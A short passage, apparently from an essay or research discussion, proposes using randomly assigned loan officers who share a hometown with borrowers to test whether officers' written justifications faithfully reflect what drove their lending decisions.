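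The approvals could still support a test of faithfulness that nobody seems to have run. The company assigns applications at random, so chance determines whether a borrower gets an officer from the same hometown. About 5% of the loans, or about 925, involved such a pair. Researchers could compare what officers wrote about these borrowers with what other officers wrote about borrowers from the same towns. If officers praised family support or business prospects more often when the borrower came from their own hometown, and the praise predicted repayment less well, some of it was probably hiding the influence of the shared hometown. If the comments were no different, the shared hometown would have influenced the lending terms without affecting the reasons officers gave.

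The lack of reports on refusals would complicate the comparison, because an officer who is lenient towards people from home also approves weaker applicants, who may give the officer less to praise. A lender elsewhere could avoid this problem by keeping reports on both approvals and refusals. It could also show a random half of its officers how much each input contributed to the model's output, to test whether seeing this changes how well their comments match the factors that influenced their decisions.
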